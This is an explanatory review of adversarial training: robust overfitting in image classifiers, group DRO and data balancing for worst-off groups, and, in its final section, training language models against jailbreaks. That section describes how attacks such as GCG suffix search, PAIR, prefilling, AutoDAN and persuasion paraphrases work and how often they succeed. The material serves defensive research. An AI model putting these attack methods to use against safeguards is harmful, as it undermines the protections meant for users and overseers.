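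Catastrophic overfitting is visible on the training images if the test attack is strong enough. Wong and colleagues detected it by running PGD on a small training batch, and by stopping there they kept a model with 38.9% accuracy from a run that would have ended at zero. The collapse can go undetected if the attack is weak. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD was still 86% after the collapse. Robust overfitting appears only on held-out images, but the training attack is enough to reveal it. Avoiding catastrophic overfitting doesn't prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues used FGSM steps small enough to avoid a collapse, the robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

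### What causes robust overfitting?

One explanation is that the training labels are overconfident. A CIFAR-10 label assigns one class a probability of 100%, however ambiguous the photograph becomes under attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that robustness falls when the network starts memorizing these labels for hard images. They found no robust overfitting when the attacker could make only small changes, which leave fewer images ambiguous. The order of difficulty was also similar for two separately trained networks (a rank correlation of 0.85), which suggests that the difficulty comes from the images.

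Their more direct test added a penalty when the network's prediction for an image moved away from a running average of its earlier predictions, which discourages sudden certainty about hard images. Accuracy under attack fell by 7.7 points between the best and final checkpoints without the penalty, and by 1.0 point with it. Softening every label by the same amount still left a fall of 4.8 points, which is some evidence that the hard images are the main problem.

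Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, tested the role of hard images by removing them. They ranked each training image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared after they removed about 30% of the images, starting with the lowest-ranked. Removing the same number at random didn't help. Most of the low-ranked images looked ambiguous but were correctly labelled. In ordinary training, however, a network trained on the harder half of the dataset was more accurate on clean images than one trained on the easier half.

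This is the cleanest of the experiments, because random removal controls for dataset size. It shows which images reduce robustness, but not how fitting them changes the network internally.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that robustness falls because the network comes to rely less on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". Early in training they help the network rule out birds and frogs. Once the loss is low, however, they hurt the network on every picture of a car by also raising the score for "truck", so training shifts weight to features that belong to cars alone. The network then relies on less evidence, which makes it easier to attack. Wei and colleagues measured how much the features behind each class's score overlapped. The overlap grew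 until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and then shrank. When a teacher network supplied softer labels, both the overlap and the robustness fell much less. These results fit the proposal, but softer labels also discourage memorization, so the soft-label experiment can't show which of the two explains the fall in robustness.

A fourth proposed explanation is that the training attack becomes too weak. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, point out that training can lower its loss by making the inner search less effective, and that nothing in the objective prevents this. In their FGSM run, robustness collapsed at epoch 21, the same epoch at which FGSM's changes became no more harmful than random noise to a separately trained network. Letting the attack learn its own starting points and step size mostly prevented the drop.

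This is good evidence about catastrophic overfitting, but it fits robust overfitting less well. Li, Liu and colleagues did find that a five-step attack fell further behind a twenty-step one as training went on. But if the training attack had simply become weak, it shouldn't find more failures on test images late in training, and it does. As a rough check, Dong, Xu and colleagues found that replacing the ten-step attack with a 1,000-step one lowered accuracy by a further 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.2 points at the last. The difference is 0.8 points, so a weaker attack could explain only a small part of the 7.7-point fall. The other three explanations could all be true together. Labels that express certainty about ambiguous images may push a network to memorize details and drop features that would have helped it on new images.

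### Has anyone seen the same curve in language models?

The closest large study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), found no such fall. The researchers turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then trained them in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool each time. The attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a short string of text that changes the model's answer when added to the end of the input. The researchers later attacked the checkpoint saved after each round, using held-out examples. With one search per example, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The steady supply of new attacked examples may have helped,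 whereas CIFAR-10 training reuses the same 50,000 photographs every epoch.

Smaller experiments had mixed results. *ProTransformer* (2024) reports the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, under four attacks during five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on news classification. Accuracy rose substantially under three attacks and slightly under the other. Under three of the four, it finished below its peak by at most 3.3 points, which could easily be noise. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), robustness on held-out data was highest after the last of twelve epochs in one setting, while two or three epochs were enough in others.

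*It's Morphin' Time!* (2020) fine-tuned a translation model on sentences with altered word endings. One epoch made the model much more robust, but three more made it less robust to new attacks. These epochs reused a fixed set of attacked sentences, so the model may have fitted those attacks too closely. Robust overfitting, by contrast, occurs even when the inner search runs again for every update.

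No one seems to have published robustness measurements at successive checkpoints for chat models trained against jailbreaks, so we don't know whether they overfit in this way. Fine-tuning usually makes far fewer passes over its data than the 200 epochs in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which should lower the risk. But safety data can include borderline requests firmly labeled "refuse" or "answer", which resemble the ambiguous photographs that caused trouble for image classifiers. A model might also overfit to the few kinds of attack in its training data, a separate problem that can occur even if robustness to those attacks never falls.

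## Does training on the worst-off group raise its accuracy?

Group DRO can raise accuracy on the worst-off group by tens of percentage points, but only when something keeps the network from memorizing its training data. Simpler methods often achieve most of that gain.

The usual test case is Waterbirds, the bird dataset mentioned earlier, which Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training images fall into four groups:

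| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four counts as Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, but with "land" and "water" swapped.

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. This is a spurious correlation, the kind of pattern that leads to the shortcuts described earlier. A classifier that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land.

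### How the group weights change

Group DRO gives every group a weight and trains on the weighted loss. With q_g for the weight of group g, ℓ_g for its average loss and η for a step size, each round has four steps:

1. Measure ℓ_g for each group with the current model.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η · ℓ_g).
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the gradient of the weighted loss, Σ q_g · ℓ_g.

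The published algorithm applies the same principle to one randomly chosen group per round. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues use similar exponential weights but assign them to individual adversarial prompts, while group DRO gives all the examples in a group the same weight.

In an example with a step size of 0.5, two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.5 and start with equal weights. In the first round, the weights become 0.5 × exp(0.05) = 0.526 and 0.5 × exp(0.75) = 1.059. Dividing by their sum gives 0.33 and 0.67. If the losses stay fixed, the harder group's weight rises to 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.97 over the next four rounds.

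In real training, the harder group's loss would usually fall as its weight grew. But the weights depend on all the losses so far, so they lag behind changes in the losses. Suppose that after round five the harder group's loss drops to 0.1 and the other group's rises to 0.5. The other group then needs 18 rounds to get back to half the weight.

Sagawa and colleagues chose to adjust the group weights gradually because they found an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group had the highest current average loss, unstable in some settings. One might expect this instability, since a hard maximum causes oscillation. For convex losses, they prove a guarantee for the averaged parameters like the one described earlier. Group DRO's running time is within 5% of ordinary training's, so it is far faster than PGD training.

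### Why the plain method failed in large networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, on CelebA (the celebrity photographs with the hair-colour task) and on MultiNLI (the sentence pairs in which words like "never" signal a contradiction). They first trained networks to fit the data almost perfectly. With both ordinary training and group DRO, the networks got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group, but test accuracy in the worst group stayed low. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with ordinary training and no higher with group DRO.

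Once every group's training loss is close to zero, the group weights barely change. If the two losses are 0.001 and 0.003, a step size of 0.5 changes the ratio of the weights by only 0.1% per round. The model is also close to optimal for both average and worst-group loss, because both are near zero. What it has learned may still be useless for new images, since a network could use the background to classify the 4,555 matching images and memorize the other 240.

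Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with one shortcut feature, one genuine feature and 1,200 noise features. An ordinary linear classifier used the shortcut to classify the majority of examples and memorized the exceptions using the noise.

The remedy is to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on squared weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. In other runs, they stopped training early. A network constrained in this way gets some training examples wrong, and ordinary training and group DRO lead to different errors. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on test images. Group DRO's was 97.5% and 84.6%.

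Their test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset and training | Ordinary: worst group | Ordinary: average | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, near-perfect fit | 60.0 | 97.3 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7 | 93.8 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Waterbirds, best settings | 63.7 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, near-perfect fit | 41.1 | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
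| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0 | 94.6 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| CelebA, best settings | 47.8 | 94.9 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI, near-perfect fit | 65.7 | 82.5 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI, best settings | 66.4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

With the best settings for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 28, 41 and 11 points on the three datasets and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Regularization without group DRO would have been harmful, since early stopping cut the ordinary Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. The right kind of regularization also depends on the model. A stronger weight penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

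Small groups still generalize worse. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only about a point.

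Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for some models the weights given to training examples do not affect the final model. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training.) The result holds for linear models trained with a squared-error loss on linearly independent inputs, as long as the training loss reaches zero.

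For example, suppose a model with three parameters starts at (0, 0, 0) and learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and −1 for the input (0, 1, 1). Each gradient step adds some multiple of each input to the parameters, whatever weights the two examples have. The only combination of the inputs that gives both correct answers is the first minus the second, which is (1, −1, 0). Training therefore reaches the same model under every weighting, though the weights change the steps it takes to get there.

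They extend the result to very wide networks and show that a regularization penalty changes the outcome only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In a demonstration with six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed group weights and group DRO all reached the same 784 parameters. This was still true with a weak penalty, but not with a strong one. The theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the group weights settle to fixed values. Real networks are not as wide or trained for as long, and the 17-point gain on Waterbirds without extra regularization suggests that group weights can still have some effect on them.

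Adding random noise to the gradients can replace the weight penalty. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, took the idea from privacy research. If no single example has much influence on the trained model, the model must behave similarly on training data and new data, including in small groups. Replacing the penalty with noise raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 78.0% on MultiNLI and from 67.3% to 71.3% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. But it lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 56.4% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, so noise isn't a dependable substitute. Noise also reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, cutting the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from about 30 points to under 10.

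### Balancing the data instead

A trainer could instead show the model every group equally often, without adjusting group weights during training. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, about 3 and 6 points below group DRO. Average accuracy was 95.1% and 92.9%, no worse than group DRO's. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, reaching 64.8% in the worst group and 81.2% on average.

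Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 50 random combinations of settings for each method and five runs of each combination. They also tried discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves just 224 images. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
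| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding down to equal sizes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Leaving out MultiNLI, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Discarding data was also about seven times faster per epoch.

Ordinary training did much better in this comparison than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, especially on CelebA (79.7% against 47.8%). The wider search, which included learning rates and batch sizes, probably explains much of the difference. Group DRO beat a well-tuned ordinary network by only 7.2 points on CelebA and 1.6 on Waterbirds, where Group DRO's results also varied a lot between runs.

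MultiNLI provides the main evidence for group DRO. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain the negation words, so the shortcut affects few examples. Balancing the groups by cutting each to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is too drastic for such a mild correlation, whereas group DRO can add only as much weight as a group needs.

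Discarding data also has the advantage that it hardly depends on regularization. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for equal sampling, but by only 1.5 points when data were discarded to make the groups equal in size. This fits the theory, because removing an example changes what the network has to fit, while reweighting it may not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data lowers worst-group error for a type of linear classifier when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

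Another approach retrains only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much influence.

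They therefore kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with equal-sized groups. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, and average accuracy was 94.2%, 91.3% and 82.1%, respectively. No worst-group figure is more than 3 points below Sagawa and colleagues' best group DRO result. Fitting the new layer takes minutes on a single GPU.

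Last-layer retraining can only reuse what the network has already learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied the method on medical data, among other things, and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains vulnerable to spurious correlations.

A more recent comparison favours balancing more clearly. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on data from two sources, such as two sets of clinical notes, with positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other. They then reversed that relationship in the test data. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% for both ordinary training and group DRO, 60% for last-layer retraining, 64% for balancing the data by repeating examples and 65% for balancing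 it by discarding some. Balancing beat group DRO on all three datasets, but they tested only one direction of reversal, and results varied widely between runs on some datasets.

All of these comparisons use group labels to choose the final model, even when training doesn't need them. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped by 14.9 points for group DRO, 10.4 for equal group sizes and 15.6 for ordinary training. So a developer with few group labels should probably put them in the validation set first.

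### Groups that are mislabelled or impossible to learn

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, on the assumption that the model can reduce that loss. Suppose random errors have flipped 20% of one group's labels. The best achievable log loss on new examples from that group is 0.50, even for a model that knows the error rate. If a clean group's loss is 0.05 and both groups start with equal weights, a step size of 0.5 gives the noisy group 99% of the weight after 20 rounds. More training can't reduce the noisy group's loss, and the clean group's loss doesn't affect the objective until it also exceeds 0.50. A network could bring the training loss to zero by memorizing the flipped labels, but group DRO needs regularization, which is meant to prevent memorization.

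Group DRO averages out isolated errors, so they do less damage than in methods that train on the hardest individual examples. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied two of those methods, which developers use when they have no group labels for training. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, both were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again but barely affected ordinary training.

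The paper's remedy, also called DORO, ignores a small fraction of examples with the highest losses and trains on the hardest of the rest. Applied to a method that averages the loss over the worst part of the data, it raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 63.9% to 68.0% and average accuracy from 89.1% to 90.5%. Ordinary training reached 64.6% and 92.0%, respectively. On CelebA, DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training.

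Labelling errors and rare but valid examples can both have a high loss, so ignoring high-loss examples can remove both. Ignoring the 1% of Waterbirds images with the highest loss would remove about 48 images, and the dataset has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Zhai and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose at first as they ignored more examples and then fell.

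Other remedies change how the groups are weighted. One penalizes weights that are far from equal. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier and T = 1, losses of 0.50 and 0.05 give the noisy group 61% of the weight, however long training lasts. Another subtracts an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss, so that the weights depend only on the loss that training could remove. This needs a good estimate, because if the estimate is too high, the method will neglect a group that could have improved.

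### Groups of people and sources of text

In language model training, the groups can be people who want different things from the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a single reward model to everyone's judgments about which of two answers is better, then trains the language model to get a high reward.

Suppose 90% of people want short answers and 10% want detailed ones, and each person gets a reward of 1 for the preferred kind and 0 for the other. Always giving short answers maximizes the average reward, at 0.9, but leaves the minority with 0. Maximizing the reward of the worse-off group means giving each kind of answer half the time. Both groups then get 0.5, so the average falls to 0.5. The loss is smaller if the model can find answers that satisfy both groups.

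Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this objective in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They sort people into groups by their judgments, learn a reward model for each group, and train the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards. In tests with the small model GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, they report that this improved win rates over conventional RLHF by more than 16% on average, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority. The models evidently gave answers that suited both groups better than a strict trade-off would allow.

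*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the original algorithm. Its method trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and gives more weight to groups with a high cumulative loss. On data about opinions in different countries, it improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups. The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with an unrelated and much more widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

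Unlearnable groups are a particular concern with preferences. If the members of one group agree about the better answer 90% of the time, the lowest possible log loss for predicting their choices is 0.33. If another group's members agree only 60% of the time, it is 0.67. A method that compares raw losses will keep adding weight to the divided group, although no single model can satisfy all its members. Choosing the groups also involves a value judgment, because using the minimum across groups gives a group of ten people as much influence as a group of ten thousand.

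In pretraining, where a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, the groups can be sources such as encyclopedias, books and computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO in *DoReMi* to choose how much text to take from each. They trained a model with 280 million parameters, weighting each source by how far the model's loss exceeded a reference model's, so that text didn't get a high weight just for being inherently unpredictable. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, keeping the resulting mixture fixed. Its average accuracy on later tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the dataset's default mixture, and its predictions were better on every source, even those that received less weight.

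Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, add a look-ahead step similar in purpose to the extragradient and optimistic methods, but apply it only to the group weights. This takes little memory because there are far fewer groups than model parameters. They prove that, under certain conditions on the inputs, their algorithm can learn a single artificial neuron even when the labels contain arbitrary errors. The neuron's error is then at most a constant multiple of the best achievable worst-group loss, plus a small remainder. They also report promising results for the look-ahead step on language-model pretraining benchmarks, but their proof doesn't extend to networks of that size.

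## How are language models trained against jailbreaks, and which attacks still work?

Group DRO needs predefined groups, but nobody can list every jailbreak in advance. Trainers instead search for inputs that jailbreak the current model and train it to refuse them. Most recent methods search with continuous attacks, which take far less computation than searching over words. This training stops many optimized attacks, but fluent prompts unlike those in the training data often still work.

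### Why searching over words is slow

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. As noted earlier, PGD's small steps don't work on text.

GCG, the suffix attack mentioned earlier, uses gradients to estimate which single-token swaps would make a harmful answer more probable. It then runs the model on hundreds of these swaps, keeps the best and repeats. The estimates are unreliable because gradients are accurate only for small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so most of the computation goes into testing candidates. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

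An earlier method, R2D2, used GCG as its inner step. It ran only a few GCG steps per search to save time, but each search still took 2,565 forward passes (running the model) and 5 backward passes (computing a gradient). The continuous attack that Xhonneux and colleagues propose takes 10 of each. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 166 million passes, while their two methods needed 234,000 and 553,000, roughly 700 and 300 times fewer.

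### Continuous adversarial training

A model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding, a list of typically thousands of numbers. These numbers can change gradually, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each safety example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, which in their data is always "Sorry, I can't do that." One round goes as follows:

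1. The model looks up the embeddings of the request.
2. The program computes how each number in them affects the probability of the harmful answer, and shifts every number a little in the direction that raises it.
3. It does this ten times. The total shift for each token has to stay within a limit, which they set at 5–10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model.
4. The outer step holds the shift δ fixed and updates the model to make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
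5. The same update also trains the model on ordinary conversations, without any attack, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The loss for steps 4 and 5 has three terms:

−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt)

Suppose the shifted embeddings give the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 60%. The first term is then 1.61 and the second −0.51, and training lowers both.

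The second term can fall without limit, because the logarithm has no lower bound. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as raising the refusal's probability from one in a thousand to certainty. A model could therefore keep lowering its loss by making answers it would almost never give even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to the first two terms, beyond which the gradient is a thousand times weaker.

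Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model without one. Let m be the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer have grown. The loss is

(m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, for example, the target for m is 2. Training then moves the odds toward about 7.4 times their original value and lowers them if they go higher, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

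They tested both methods on small open-weight models, using 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt, succeeded on 40% of requests against a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against one trained with CAT. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO stopped PAIR, GCG and a third attack on all 40 requests. But with so few requests, a model that fails 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B models trained with CAT.

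The attacks seem to matter, because CAPO did not make Gemma-2B more robust when the researchers left out the perturbations. A single large attack step worked about as well as ten small ones, although one-step searches can fail abruptly on images. Resistance to the continuous attack also predicted resistance to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. That correlation would give the reported p-value of 0.0075 if only four models were compared, so the exact correlation means little.

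### Perturbing hidden layers and paraphrases

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's vectors as they pass through the dozens of layers after the embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the vectors at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a change there might stand for many different wordings. Their perturbations push the model towards a particular harmful answer, whereas earlier versions only pushed it away from the desired one. The earlier versions did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

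They compared three versions of Llama3-8B. The numbers are the percentage of attacks that an automated judge counted as successful:

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Refusal training without attacks | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and hidden layers | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Refusal training without attacks removed most of the weakness to prefilling and GCG here, unlike in the Gemma-2B experiment. Some of the gains that papers credit to adversarial training may therefore come from the extra refusal examples. The last row combines two kinds of perturbation, so we can't tell how much perturbing the hidden layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks counted as successes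 may be the judge's mistakes, and they could still jailbreak the strongest model by hand.

Another approach, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), skips the search. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, ReFAT subtracts the average hidden vector for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones. Adding this difference to a harmful request's hidden vector makes the model treat the request more like a harmless one, and ReFAT trains the model to refuse anyway.

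In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues start the continuous attack from a rewritten request. Their program rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The attack can therefore reach any allowed perturbation of any rewrite. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and the other half use the originals.

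| Method | What the inner step changes |
|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in a suffix |
| CAT and CAPO | Embeddings of the original request |
| Latent adversarial training | Vectors at several hidden layers |
| ReFAT | Hidden vectors, by a fixed shift with no search |
| MixAT | Embeddings of the request or a paraphrase |

Dékány and colleagues measured worst-case robustness by counting a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeded. Of 40 HarmBench requests, the attacks broke 90% on the original Llama3-8B, 82.5% after CAT and 70% after training on the paraphrases without perturbing them. Alternating between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed originals during training reduced this to 37.5%. MixAT, which perturbs the paraphrases themselves, reduced it to 25%. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered it to 15%, but training took about eight times as long.

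The paper's summary gives MixAT's rate as under 20%, compared with over 50% for earlier defences. On Llama3-8B, only the version with GCG suffixes gets below 20%. MixAT also needs new attacks as the model changes during training. When the researchers generated all the attacks against the original model before training, the rate for standard MixAT rose from 25% to 52.5%.

### Why might perturbed embeddings help against real prompts?

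Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against prompts that people can type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical account. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with no nonlinear parts. The prompt contains N worked examples of a linear relationship, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. The test attack instead shifts the inputs of the last k examples by up to ρ.

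They prove that the loss under the test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + kρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger ε makes the first term smaller, so training on perturbed embeddings gives a better guarantee against altered inputs.

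The simplest case shows the mechanism. With one input feature of variance 1 and many examples, their solution reduces to the correct prediction multiplied by

w² / (w² + ε²)

where w is the factor by which the embedding scales the input. Without perturbations, the multiplier is 1. With ε = w, it is one half. An attacker who tampers with the examples influences the prediction through the same multiplier, so the attacker's influence halves too. The model has become less sensitive to its examples in general, and its predictions from honest examples are now too small.

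The result is a reasonable explanation of why robustness could transfer from embeddings to text, but it doesn't prove that this happens in chatbots. The bound uses the trained model's embedding matrix, whose singular values may change with ε. If w doubled along with ε in the example above, the multiplier would stay the same. The constant in the bound doesn't shrink either. Predicting a number from examples is also very different from refusing a harmful request, although Fu and Wang argue that the two are similar enough for the comparison to be useful.

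The formula suggests that models are more robust when none of their singular values are very large or very small. Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT and tested the result on six language models. They attacked each model with every prompt five times and averaged the results. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with ordinary CAT to 15.6%, and PAIR's fell from 13.4% to 4.6%. But on Vicuna-7B, PAIR's rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%, though the model was much more helpful. Fu and Wang also gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in CAT, which could explain part of the difference. Making the penalty stronger or weaker had no consistent effect, so these experiments only weakly support the theory.

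### Giving the hardest examples more weight

CAT and CAPO search for the worst case for each request, then average the resulting losses. WARDEN, the reweighting method from Zhang and colleagues, uses the same search but combines the losses using the exponential weights described earlier.

Its main addition is a way to choose T, which controls how much extra weight the hard examples get. The trainer limits how far the weights may move from equality, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the best-performing version recalculates T for every batch. For the earlier losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, a limit of 0.1 gives T ≈ 1.84 and weights of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.55.

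A batch with nearly equal losses would be treated similarly. For losses of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the same limit gives T ≈ 0.18 and weights of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53. The third example would get over half the weight even though it is only slightly harder than the others. For numerical stability, WARDEN also has a penalty that stops T from falling below a chosen value. If that value is 1, the weights in the second batch are a more sensible 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

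The results for Mistral-7B are the most favourable to the method. They show the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 40 HarmBench requests:

| Training | Direct request | Human-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 77.5 | 95 | 87.5 | 85 |
| CAPO | 67.5 | 29 | 25 | 55 | 44.12 |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 32.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 27.5 | 20.63 |
| CAT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 10 |
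| CAT with WARDEN | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.75 |

AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by combining and mutating earlier ones. Adding WARDEN's reweighting to CAPO more than halved its average attack success rate, but CAT without WARDEN was still about twice as robust as CAPO with it. On this model, choosing the better base method mattered more than reweighting.

Gains were smaller where the base method already worked well. On Llama3-8B, adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered the average attack success rate from 3.1% to 1.25%. The whole difference came from GCG, which succeeded on two of 40 requests instead of five. CAPO on Llama-2-7B was already at 0%, so WARDEN could not lower it further.

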